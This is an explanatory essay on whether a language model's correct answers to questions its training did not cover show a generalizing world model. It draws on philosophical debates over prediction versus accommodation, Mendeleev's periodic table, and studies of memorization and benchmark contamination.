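# Novel prediction as a test of whether language models have generalizing world models

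## What a novel-prediction test asks of a language model

A novel-prediction test checks a theory, or anything else that yields answers, against facts that played no part in making it. The classic example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. By 1871 he had arranged the known elements largely by atomic weight, leaving gaps where none of them fitted. In *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, he predicted the properties of three missing elements from those of their neighbours, including an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 for one of them. Chemists found all three, gallium, scandium and germanium, within fifteen years. These predictions came out well, though Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, counts several looser ones that went wrong. Mendeleev recalled in an 1889 lecture that he had used the table to predict a density of about 4.7 for germanium's oxide,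 and the measured value was 4.703.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A good one gives the right figure when asked for the density of germanium. Mendeleev could not look that figure up, but the model's training text very probably contains it many times. The right answer therefore doesn't show whether the model has anything like an understanding of how the elements are related or has only memorized the number. A novel-prediction test tries to find out by using questions whose answers could not have come from the training text.

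### How a model comes to give a right answer

Training begins with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). The network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. When the real text continues differently than the network predicted, the training procedure slightly changes the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its nodes, to make the correct token more likely next time. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, give the example of Llama 2, a Meta model that is small by current standards, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

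This first stage is called pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers then refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, as in mathematics and coding. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers often connect the finished model to web search or databases of recent facts. A tester has to disconnect these first, because an answer fetched from a website is not evidence about the network.

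Pre-training keeps any method of predicting the next token that reduces error, without favouring one over another. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" occurs many times in the training data, so a network can get its last word right by memorizing the sentence. The sum 4,817 + 2,096 may occur once or never, so a network that gets it right has probably learned some way of adding.

Memorization means answering by reproducing training text or a close variant of it. Researchers often use a narrower definition that counts only exact reproduction. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models take in facts, tests whether a model given the first part of a training passage produces the rest exactly. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), on models that write code, also describes exact reproduction as a prominent definition, and contrasts it with generalization, the use of patterns in the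 training data to produce something new. Exact reproduction is too strict a measure for a novel-prediction test, because models very often learn a fact without storing any document that states it. A model trained on forty wordings of the density of germanium may reproduce none of them and still have only stored the number.

The verbatim measure can also overcount memorization. Anyone can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" without having memorized a particular page. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore counts a reproduced passage as extracted from memory only if the model generates it with a probability high enough to indicate memorization rather than easy guessing.

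A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, cannot distinguish these cases because it does not record where each answer came from. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and then OpenAI, which had released the set in 2024, stopped reporting results on it.

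OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence that models had memorized material from the benchmark. The company used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifying number, produced the corrected line of code and the line numbers where it belonged. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require, and the model's chain of thought contained a recollection of roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Visible reasoning can therefore include memorized material,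 as any other output can.

The models may have worked out some of the correct repairs rather than remembered them. The same audit looked at 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or the descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some of those tests rejected correct repairs, which lowered the score even as memory raised it. A score of 80% could therefore come from many different mixtures of memory and skill. Scores on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since gone back to examine that benchmark too.

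Deleting exact copies of the test from the training data would not be enough to make the test novel. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items that had the same content as test items but different wording. The models improved even on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks, so they had learned more about the benchmark than about its subject.

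A model can also answer correctly by using a shortcut. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell recalls a network for classifying photographs of skin lesions that tended to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in the training photographs. The network did well on photographs like those it had trained on without repeating stored answers, but it had learned the wrong cue.

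### World models, weak and strong

Such a network lacks what is usually called a world model, though people use the term loosely. Mitchell describes world models as compressed models of how parts of the world work, which capture causes and can be run to get predictions. Mitchell also passes on a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, illustrated with the solar system. At the bottom is a look-up table, which answers only the questions stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, gives tomorrow's positions but can't show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Predicting that change requires a simulator that includes gravity.

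Much of the published evidence concerns a weak sense of the term: a network has a world model if someone can read information about the world from its internal state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this exact. They treat the network as a function from inputs to outputs and cut it at an intermediate layer, so that a first part, f₁, turns an input into an internal state. The world reaches the network only through some process of observation, α, such as people writing reviews. The internal state contains a world model if there is an understandable way φ of describing the world, and a simple function g, such that

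φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world, at least to a good approximation. In words, describing the world directly and reading the description off the network give the same result. The requirement that g be simple matters a great deal, since a sufficiently complicated g could do the modelling itself.

One example is a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable text by fixing that neuron's value. The network therefore contained the information and used it to produce its output. Li and colleagues treat use as a separate condition, because a network may contain information that it never uses.

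Researchers usually look for g by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts one property from a network's internal activations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes on Llama 2 to recover the rough coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from their names. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran part of that analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which other words tend to occur near a given word. No network processes the name in this version, but the vectors still accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57% in year of death.

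The Llama 2 probes had done considerably better, at 88 to 91%. But where Barenholtz could examine the advantage, it came mostly from putting people in the right century and places in the right country. The probes improved much less at ordering them correctly within those groups, and a real map or timeline should be accurate at both levels. Even a list of neighbouring words contains a world model in the weak sense, at least to some extent, so finding one in a language model is little evidence of a generalizing one.

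In the strong sense, a world model is an internal structure that captures the entities, states and rules of a domain well enough to give right answers in cases the training data did not cover. This is the sense that novel prediction can test, and the one this report uses from here on. It requires more than accuracy. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, but that it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. The program would make no errors on the ordinary board, but its table would be useless on a four-by-four board. Having a world model is also a matter of domain and degree. A language model might have one for chess and none for plumbing, or might combine a partial one with many shortcuts.

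### What a right answer is evidence for

Philosophers of science distinguish between the facts a theory accommodates, which its maker used to build it, and the facts it predicts, which its maker did not use. Mendeleev, for example, used the atomic weights of zinc and arsenic to build his periodic table, which predicted the atomic weight of germanium. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also records an older usage, in which a prediction was a consequence that nobody had yet verified when the theory appeared.

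Machine-learning researchers use the word "prediction" much more loosely than philosophers do. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) point out in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that these researchers call every output a prediction, even when the model trained on that input. They apply the philosophers' distinction between accommodation and prediction to models. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and otherwise a prediction. They doubt that the distinction is sharp, because a new input can share most of its patterns with training inputs.

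Whether a language model's hypothesis is true and whether the model understands the subject are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model proposes that a certain compound blocks a certain enzyme, and a laboratory finds that it does. The result supports the hypothesis regardless of where it came from. If the model took the idea from an obscure thesis, chemists still have no reason to doubt that the compound blocks the enzyme, but the result no longer gives them a reason to think that the model understands enzymes.

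Suppose someone invents a world with a different law of motion, and the model correctly works out what would happen there. This gives some support to the claim that the model contains a structure for reasoning about motion, but none to any theory about nature, since the law is false. The claim about the model is the theory under test here, and the model's answers to new questions are the observations.

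Success on such questions would not prove that a language model has a generalizing world model. Ladyman and Nefdt note that the best Earth-centred models predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures, even though the planets orbit the Sun. In their view, a successful prediction does not imply that a model accurately represents the real structure of its subject, although scientific realists take persistent success as a sign that it does. For language models, a single right answer to a new question should be treated as weak evidence, and a long run of right answers to questions that shortcuts would get wrong as much stronger evidence.

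### The questions and the order of the work

Some test items are about things whose names were not in the model's training data. For example, a tester could ask, "Tessolite scratches quartz, and topaz scratches tessolite. Will tessolite scratch window glass?" Tessolite is an invented mineral, so the model cannot have memorized a sentence about it, but anyone who knows that materials can be ranked by hardness, and that quartz is harder than glass, can answer yes.

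Other items alter a property or a law. The time a pendulum takes to swing grows with the square root of its length, so a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. A tester can tell the model to suppose that the time grows in direct proportion to the length, then ask how much longer the swing takes when the length is quadrupled. The right answer is now four times as long, so a model that relies on memory will wrongly answer twice as long.

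Tests that use discoveries made after a model's training come closest to Mendeleev's own case. If a model's training text ends in March and chemists first make a certain compound in September, a tester can give the model the compound's structure and ask for its boiling point. No measurement existed in March, so the model can't be recalling one. But estimates, or measurements of very similar compounds, may already have been published, and a careful tester would have to look for them.

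Anyone who builds a novel-prediction test first has to decide what counts as new. That depends on why philosophers gave novelty any weight, and on whether their reasons apply to a network trained on much of the internet. The next steps are to find questions that a language model could answer with a world model but not from memory or word association, and to check the training data for leaked answers. After that, it makes sense to choose among questions about unfamiliar entities, altered laws and later discoveries, or to go further and train a model only on old text, so that a century of known science is new to it. The last steps are to score the answers and judge how far the score should change anyone's mind. The discussion below follows that order.

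## Why a successful prediction may support a theory more than a fit to known data

Scientists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often explained their observations with things they could not observe, such as a fluid of heat or an ether that carries light. Critics pointed out that anyone can adjust such a hypothesis until it fits the known facts. William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher and historian of science, replied that some of these hypotheses also led to correct predictions of things nobody had yet seen. He thought that a theory could not make a surprising prediction correctly by chance, so a theory that did so had to be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed. As *Prediction versus Accommodation* recounts, Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them much weight.

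Philosophers now call Whewell's side predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), took Mill's side but tried to explain why predictivism seems right. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other reason for it, while people who propose one afterwards may have no reason beyond the data. The earlier hypothesis deserves more confidence because of that other reason. Keynes thought that if the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data gives it no extra support.

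Karl Popper valued predictions because they could prove a theory wrong. He complained that the followers of Marx and Freud could explain anything that happened, whereas Einstein's theory of relativity implied definite results that might have turned out false. He considered a theory unscientific if it implied no such results. But he also believed that no evidence makes a theory probable, so he did not hold that predictions confirm a theory more than accommodations do.

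In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus use three scientists to illustrate the intuition behind predictivism. The first derives a result from her theory, then runs an experiment that confirms it. The second collects the evidence, then alters her theory to fit it. The third collects the evidence in secret, fits her theory to it, and presents the result as a successful prediction. Most people would say that the third scientist cheated, and it is hard to see what she would gain by this if predictions carried no extra weight.

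One objection to predictivism, which Syrjänen (2022) describes in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, is that whether a theorist happened to know a fact is an accident of biography and doesn't change the logical relation between the theory and the fact. Predictivism also seems to reward ignorance, because a theorist who avoids looking at half of the evidence can later count that half as predicted, though a careful reasoner would have used all of it.

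### What makes a fact new

Popper, and later Imre Lakatos, counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory was made. The orbit of Mercury shows the problem with this definition, called temporal novelty. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts a little faster than it should under Newton's theory. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein published general relativity, which gives the right figure. By the temporal definition, Einstein only accommodated the shift, but he would have predicted it with the same theory if astronomers had discovered it after he published.

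In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. He illustrated this with the claim that Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to build general relativity. But that is a different condition, because a theorist can set out to explain a fact without using it to build the theory. Most later writers have preferred this second condition, which they call use-novelty. A fact is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if everybody already knew it.

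Use-novelty also has a problem, because it seems to make a theory's standing depend on what the theorist was thinking. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions do not matter in this way. John Worrall, who has defended use-novelty since the 1970s, answers that the test is whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory. If the theory can be reached without using the fact, then the fact is novel, whatever the theorist had in mind.

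In 1974, Alan Musgrave defined a consequence of a theory as novel if it does not also follow from the best rival theory, without any reference to the theorist. By this definition, the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion is novel for general relativity because it does not follow straightforwardly from Newtonian mechanics.

Northcott's *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* compares a hypothesis H with a rival H* using the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | H*), which is the probability of the evidence E if H is true divided by its probability if H* is true. Once the dollar has risen, economists can offer many explanations, such as expectations of higher interest rates, good manufacturing figures or traders taking profits. Each would have led to a rise, so the ratio between any two of them is 1 and the rise favours neither. Far fewer economists will have forecast the rise, and a correct forecast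 does favour the hypothesis behind it. Northcott accepts that accommodation is enough when there are no plausible rivals. For example, economists are confident that a rapid expansion of the money supply caused the German hyperinflation of 1923, although they worked that out from past data.

### Facts that went into the theory

The null support thesis, an extreme form of predictivism, holds that a theory gets no support from the facts it was built to fit. Ronald Giere argued for it in 1984. He reasoned that if the known facts went into the theory, the fit was certain in advance, so those facts could not have refuted the theory.

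Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, and repeats this for a large number of draws, k. If r of the draws are black, the obvious hypothesis is that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to r/k. With 300 black draws in 1,000, that is about 30%. This hypothesis is derived from the data, and the data still support it very well, because there is good reason to accept the background model, in which every draw has the same chance of being black and only that chance is unknown.

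Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, found the flaw in Giere's reasoning. Giere had shown only that a hypothesis constructed to fit the data will fit whatever the data are, which doesn't mean that it would fit even if it were false. Suppose a teacher calculates a class's average score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The result is bound to fit the scores, whatever they are, but correct arithmetic can't produce a false average. In Mayo's account, evidence supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, one that it would very probably have failed if it were false. The class average passes such a test, even though the teacher calculated it from the evidence.

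Severity also explains why accommodation is sometimes suspect. Mayo discusses a study of how infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, relate to later traits, such as nail biting. The researchers compared so many experiences with so many traits that some pairs were likely to correlate by chance. Anyone who then presents the strongest correlation as a discovery has relied on a test that some pair or other would almost certainly have passed. Douglas and Magnus think severity is the right idea in a controlled experiment but can't replace prediction elsewhere, because judging a test severe means accounting for every source of error, which scientists often can't do.

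Few philosophers now defend the null support thesis. The remaining disagreement is between strong predictivism, which holds that prediction is better than accommodation in itself, and weak predictivism, which holds that a successful prediction matters because it is a sign of something else that makes a theory credible. The weak view has very little opposition. Even Robin Collins, who wrote a paper against the value of prediction, conceded that we can learn something about a theory's structure from the fact that it predicted its data. Weak predictivists disagree mainly about what prediction is a sign of.

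### Prediction as a sign of a reliable method

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines someone who watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, writes down the results, and guesses that toss 100 will be heads. A second person writes down results for all 100 tosses before the first toss, also with heads for toss 100, and the first 99 tosses come out exactly as written. The two lists are identical, and the same 99 tosses match both. Yet the people Maher talked to gave heads on toss 100 a probability of around 1/2 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

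They thought that the forecaster must have some reliable method, and Maher turns this into a calculation. Let R be the claim that a person's method is completely reliable, and suppose for simplicity that the only alternative is guesswork. A reliable method gets 99 tosses right for certain. A guesser does so with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. After 99 correct forecasts, reliability is therefore a far better explanation than luck as long as

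P(R) ≫ (1/2)⁹⁹ (1 − P(R)),

where ≫ means "is much greater than". Almost any starting opinion satisfies this. A sceptic who put the chance of reliable coin forecasting at one in a billion would still end up practically certain that this forecaster had managed it. The watcher's list leaves the sceptic at one in a billion, because anybody can copy down 99 results.

The rest of the argument goes from the method to the next toss. If ρ is the probability, given the evidence, that the method is reliable, then the probability of heads on toss 100 is ρ + (1 − ρ)/2. That is nearly 1 for the forecaster and hardly more than 1/2 for the watcher. Maher proves a general version of this. Let T be the theory that the method produced, E the evidence, and O the claim that the method had E as an input. Then, under certain conditions,

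P(T | E, not O) > P(T | E, O).

The advantage of prediction disappears if everyone is already sure that the method is reliable, or sure that it is guesswork. It can even reverse. Maher describes an experimenter who secretly tosses the coin beforehand and asks for forecasts only when toss 100 has come up tails. If the forecaster is guessing, 99 correct forecasts are no reason to expect heads on toss 100, and the request for a forecast is evidence of tails.

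How much a successful prediction supports a theory also depends on how many people tried. Eric Barnes imagines a community of coin forecasters, and Douglas and Magnus agree with him that if the community is big enough, the successful forecaster looks like a lottery winner. If 1,024 people each guess ten tosses, luck alone would produce one perfect record on average.

Marc Lange poses a harder problem by changing Maher's example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. The watcher can now see the pattern, and the watcher's guess that it will continue is about as good as the forecaster's, even though the watcher has only accommodated the results and the forecaster has predicted them. Lange concludes that people respond to whether the results seem connected. An irregular list looks like an arbitrary conjunction, a string of claims in which the truth of one is no reason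 to believe the next. Ninety-nine correct forecasts suggest that something connects the items, even if nobody can see what it is. A memorized table of densities is also an arbitrary conjunction, because even if every entry is correct, none of them helps predict the density of a substance that isn't in the table.

Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), rejects Lange's diagnosis and argues that Maher has found no scientifically important case in which the order of theory and evidence matters. Worrall seems right on that narrow point. Maher's calculation depends on whether the method used the evidence, so the result would be the same if the coin had already been tossed but the forecaster had not seen the outcomes.

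Roger White reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the theorist to an archer. An arrow in the bullseye is a sign of good aim, unless the archer painted the target around it afterwards. Similarly, if a theorist chose a theory that entails a fact, either the theorist designed it to do so or the theorist's way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth. White argues, as others had, that the theory's truth doesn't explain why it fits the facts, though people often say it would, because a theory entails a fact as a matter of logic and logical relations don't have causes. The theorist's choice of the theory does need explaining. White counts his view as strong predictivism because even fully informed scientists never know exactly how reliable their own methods are, so they learn more from each success.

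In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes (2008) focuses on why someone endorses a theory rather than how someone built it. Barnes counts a fact as novel if a scientist publicly gave the theory a high probability without relying on an observation of that fact. Suppose Peter endorses a theory before anyone has checked one of its consequences, and Alex endorses the same theory partly because the consequence has been observed. Peter must have had background beliefs that favoured the theory. When the consequence turns out to be true, it confirms those beliefs as well as the theory, so an onlooker who trusts both men has more reason to believe the theory after listening to Peter than after listening to Alex. The onlooker also has a reason to take Peter's next theory seriously.

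### Overfitting, free parameters and fudging

Maher, White and Barnes all find something good in prediction, while other philosophers start from what can go wrong with accommodation. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober point out that measurements contain errors, so even a true theory won't fit them perfectly. A theory that fits them better than a true one would is overfitted. Given ten points on a graph, a mathematician can nearly always find a polynomial curve that passes through all of them, but the curve will have followed the errors along with the pattern, and it will probably miss the eleventh point badly.

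In their example, two scientists end up with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from an early part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes her theory. Someone who can't examine the two theories has some reason to trust Penny's more, since an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the later data. Annie's theory may be just as good, but its fit to data she already had doesn't show that it is.

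If the theories are open to inspection, a formula may settle the matter. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data:

log Pr(Data | L(M)) − k.

Here M is the family, such as all straight lines, L(M) is the member that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. *Model Selection* explains that the danger of overfitting grows with the size of the family, and subtracting k corrects for this. Suppose the best straight line, with two parameters, gives the data a log probability of −20, and a wavier curve with ten parameters gives them −14. The curve fits better, but the line has the higher score, −22 against −24. Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted what once Penny's and Annie's scores are available.

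Such a score is often unavailable. Douglas and Magnus point out that the formula depends on assumptions that it can't be used to check, and that nobody knows how to count the adjustable parameters of a theory like Newtonian mechanics. They also cite Paul Churchland's 1989 version of the argument for neural networks, which describes a network that learns to distinguish rocks from explosive mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can in effect store every training example, and it then fails on new echoes. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses a later complication, "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new data. So a perfect fit to the training data doesn't prove that a model is bad, and performance on new data is the better guide.

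Worrall's account also involves adjustable parameters, but he focuses on which claim the evidence supports. *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (Scerri and Worrall, 2001) illustrates this with the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the lamp through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength from them. The fringes are conclusive evidence about the wavelength for anyone who already accepts that light is a wave, but they are not evidence that light is a wave. With the wavelength fixed, the theory also implies what pattern will appear behind a single slit, and if that pattern appears, it supports both the calculated wavelength and the wave theory.

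By this standard, facts known long before a theory can still count fully as evidence for it. Long before Ptolemy or Copernicus, astronomers knew that planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's theory implies this motion, because the Earth and the other planets overtake one another as they go round the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add extra circles and set their speeds to match what astronomers saw. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory and gives Ptolemy's little or no support. Douglas and Magnus object that Worrall's test needs a theory with clear mathematics and identifiable parameters. They suggest using temporal novelty in messier cases, since a theorist can't have used a fact that nobody knew.

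Howson thinks, much as Keynes had suggested, that parameters fully explain why prediction seems to support a theory more than fit does. Suppose two general theories each start with a probability of 20%. The first implies the evidence outright, while the second has a parameter with ten equally likely values and implies the evidence for only one of them. With that value filled in, the second becomes a specific theory whose starting probability was only 2%. Both theories now imply the evidence, so the evidence leaves the odds between them at ten to one. The theory that predicted the evidence is more probable afterward only because it was more probable before. This is a good argument against strong predictivism, but it doesn't refute weak predictivism, because in practice people often can't work out the starting probabilities, and a record of prediction is then a useful clue to them.

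Peter Lipton worried that a theorist under pressure to explain an awkward fact may fudge, by contriving an explanation to fit it. For example, chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some materials gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Nobody can contrive an explanation for a fact that hasn't yet been discovered. Scerri and Worrall reply that expert scientists can see whether an explanation is fudged, and so need not rely on suspicion. Lipton answers that scientists are poor judges of their own theories, and may sincerely think a strained explanation is natural.

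The same human weakness can also make predicted data less trustworthy. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards. A scientist whose reputation depends on a predicted result has a motive to produce it, but nobody can have doctored data to suit a theory that didn't exist yet. Dellsén claims only that accommodation is better in this one respect. How much this matters depends on who collects the data and what they stand to gain.

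### Mendeleev's predictions and what chemists made of them

Maher and Lipton both treat Mendeleev's periodic table as proof that scientists give predictions extra weight. According to Maher, chemists were sceptical of the table in 1871, although it accommodated 62 known elements. After gallium and scandium were discovered in the 1870s, chemists came to expect the third missing element, germanium, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before germanium was discovered. The evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64. Maher sees no way to explain this change of attitude unless the two new elements counted for more because Mendeleev had predicted them.

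Scerri and Worrall found little support for this story in the historical record. The Royal Society awarded the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had essentially the same table but had predicted no new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and never mentions new ones. The table also included predictions from the start, since Mendeleev's first paper, in 1869, had question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium, had not heard of Mendeleev's prediction. He could just as well have found the element in 1868, the year before that paper, and Scerri and Worrall find it bizarre to suppose that gallium would then have been much weaker evidence for the table.

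They also list more of Mendeleev's failed predictions. He expected gallium's melting point to fall between those of indium (about 155°C) and aluminium (about 660°C), but it melts at 30°C. In 1904 he predicted elements lighter than hydrogen, including one with an atomic weight of 0.17 that he believed made up the ether. If the discoveries of gallium and scandium justified confidence in his prediction of germanium, the same reasoning would have justified confidence in some elements that do not exist.

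The historian Stephen Brush had gathered the best evidence that chemists gave Mendeleev's predictions special credit in a 1996 study, though he had found no sign of such credit in his earlier studies of other episodes. Mentions of the periodic law in journals rose sharply after the discovery of gallium. Brush also examined 244 chemistry textbooks published in the United States, Britain, France and Germany between 1871 and 1890, and found that 76 mention the periodic law and 43 of those also mention the successful predictions. Scerri and Worrall stress the 33 that don't, but one could equally find it remarkable that over half of the 76 books mention three particular elements out of more than sixty. Counts like these can't show why a chemist accepted the law, and Brush himself ranks the new elements third among the reasons, behind the order among known elements and Mendeleev's corrections of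 accepted atomic weights.

Those corrections are a better case for use-novelty than for temporal novelty. Mendeleev changed the accepted atomic weight of beryllium because the old value did not fit his table. That would have been a fudge if nothing else had supported it. But two Swedish chemists later measured a gaseous compound of beryllium, calculated the atomic weight by standard methods that did not depend on the table, and got Mendeleev's value.

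The accommodation of argon supports the same point. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced the gas in 1895, with an atomic weight of about 40, and the periodic table had no place for it. Mendeleev suggested that it was really a form of nitrogen with three atoms to the molecule. Rayleigh and Ramsay considered a mixture of two unknown elements, 93.3% of one and 6.7% of the other, with the proportions chosen to give the measured atomic weight. Chemists accepted neither idea, because the only reason to believe either was that it would solve the problem. They did accept a new column for argon, helium and similar gases. Each gas had to fall between the right neighbours without disturbing the pattern elsewhere, and could easily have failed to fit. The column also had a gap at an atomic weight of about 20, which Ramsay and Morris Travers filled in 1898 when they discovered neon. Scerri and Worrall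 conclude that chemists treated the accommodation of argon as no less of a success than the prediction of new elements.

On the whole, the episode suggests that independent checks have special weight, rather than timing. Douglas and Magnus doubt that it can settle more than that, because predictions and impressive accommodations came at the same time and nobody can now separate their effects.

Mendeleev's prediction of gallium's atomic weight does fit Maher's account rather well. Mendeleev never stated the periodic law precisely. He usually averaged the atomic weights of an element's four neighbours in the table, which for selenium gives (32 + 75 + 80 + 127.5) / 4, or about 78.6, against a known value of 79. The same method gives 70.9 for gallium, but Mendeleev published "about 69" without saying why, and chemists soon measured 69.35. No written theory implied his figure. Its accuracy is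 evidence that Mendeleev had a good way of arriving at answers, even though nobody else could have written it down.

### Which of these reasons could apply to a training procedure

A language model is in a similar position, since it produces answers by a method that nobody has written down. Maher's argument applies with little change, because it requires only a method that takes in evidence and produces a hypothesis, and a way to find out whether a given fact was among the inputs. Training takes in text and produces a network. If the network is right about many facts that the text did not contain or give away, it is more probable that training has produced something reliable in that subject. White's archer example applies for the same reason, as does Hitchcock and Sober's argument about overfitting, which concerns any process that adjusts parameters to fit data.

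Other reasons depend on the builder being human. Lipton's fudging comes from a wish to save a theory, and Barnes's endorsements come from experts with background beliefs and reputations. A training procedure has no such wish, beliefs or reputation, although the company that runs it does. Dellsén's warning applies to the people around a model, because a developer who announces that a model will do well on some test has a motive to choose questions, or results to publish, that support the claim.

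Mayo's severe tests, Musgrave's comparison with rivals and Howson's starting probabilities apply to the claim that a model has a world model as they do to any other claim, because they do not concern the builder. Worrall's question, whether a fact was needed to fix a parameter, is harder to use because training fixes billions of parameters at once, and nobody can generally say which fact fixed which parameter.

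Douglas and Magnus argue that scientists need predictions mainly because they can rarely see all of a theory's structure. If they could, they could look for overfitting or fudging directly. Chemists could at least read Mendeleev's tables and see where he made an exception. Researchers cannot yet read the weights of a large language model in that way, so they must rely more on how it answers questions about facts it was not trained on.

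## When a model's correct answer counts as a prediction

Machine-learning researchers call every output a prediction. By that usage, even a table of stored answers makes predictions, so calling a model's correct answers predictions doesn't show that they deserve the credit philosophers give to predictions.

To avoid testing a model on items it was trained on, engineers split their data at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. A correct answer on a held-back item seems use-novel, since nobody used that item to build the model. But Pizzochero and Ratti argue that such an answer is an accommodation, and that most successful answers from trained models are accommodations or close to it.

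### From theories to trained models

Under White's definitions, whether a theory predicted a fact depends on whether the theorist constructed the theory to entail it. White compared theorizing to taking a theory off a shelf that already holds every possible theory, and the comparison fits neural network training well. The network's architecture determines which models are on the shelf, one for each setting of the weights, and training selects one of them.

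Two other parts of the definitions need more work. White required the fact to be true, and Pizzochero and Ratti ask instead that the output be correct by some independent standard, such as a pathologist's diagnosis. White also required the theory to entail the fact. A network learns by induction, but once training is over its weights and architecture determine what comes out for any input, much as a theory and a set of starting conditions determine an observation. (A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so its weights determine how probable each answer is, not which one appears.)

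Under the translated definitions, only correct answers count as accommodations or predictions. A correct answer is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that answer for that input, and a prediction otherwise.

Pizzochero and Ratti claim that training selects a model for patterns, not just for its answers to the training items. If training selected only for those answers, every other correct answer would be a prediction. They take their idea of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Anyone can describe such a picture by listing all 900 dots, but if the dots form five evenly spaced bars, a much shorter description will do. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. A trained network is also a kind of short description, because it replaces a list of every training example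 with a compact rule for getting from inputs to outputs. So training selected the model to answer a new input correctly to the extent that the input contains patterns that training selected for.

Experiments on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, support this claim. CLIP recognizes sketches of objects well, and *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) tested whether this was because it had trained on nearly identical sketches. Close matches did help a version trained on web images, which got about 35% of test sketches right when its training data contained nothing similar and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate. But when the researchers removed the 8.3 million training images that most resembled the test sketches and retrained the model from scratch, accuracy fell only from 50.2% to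 44.8%.

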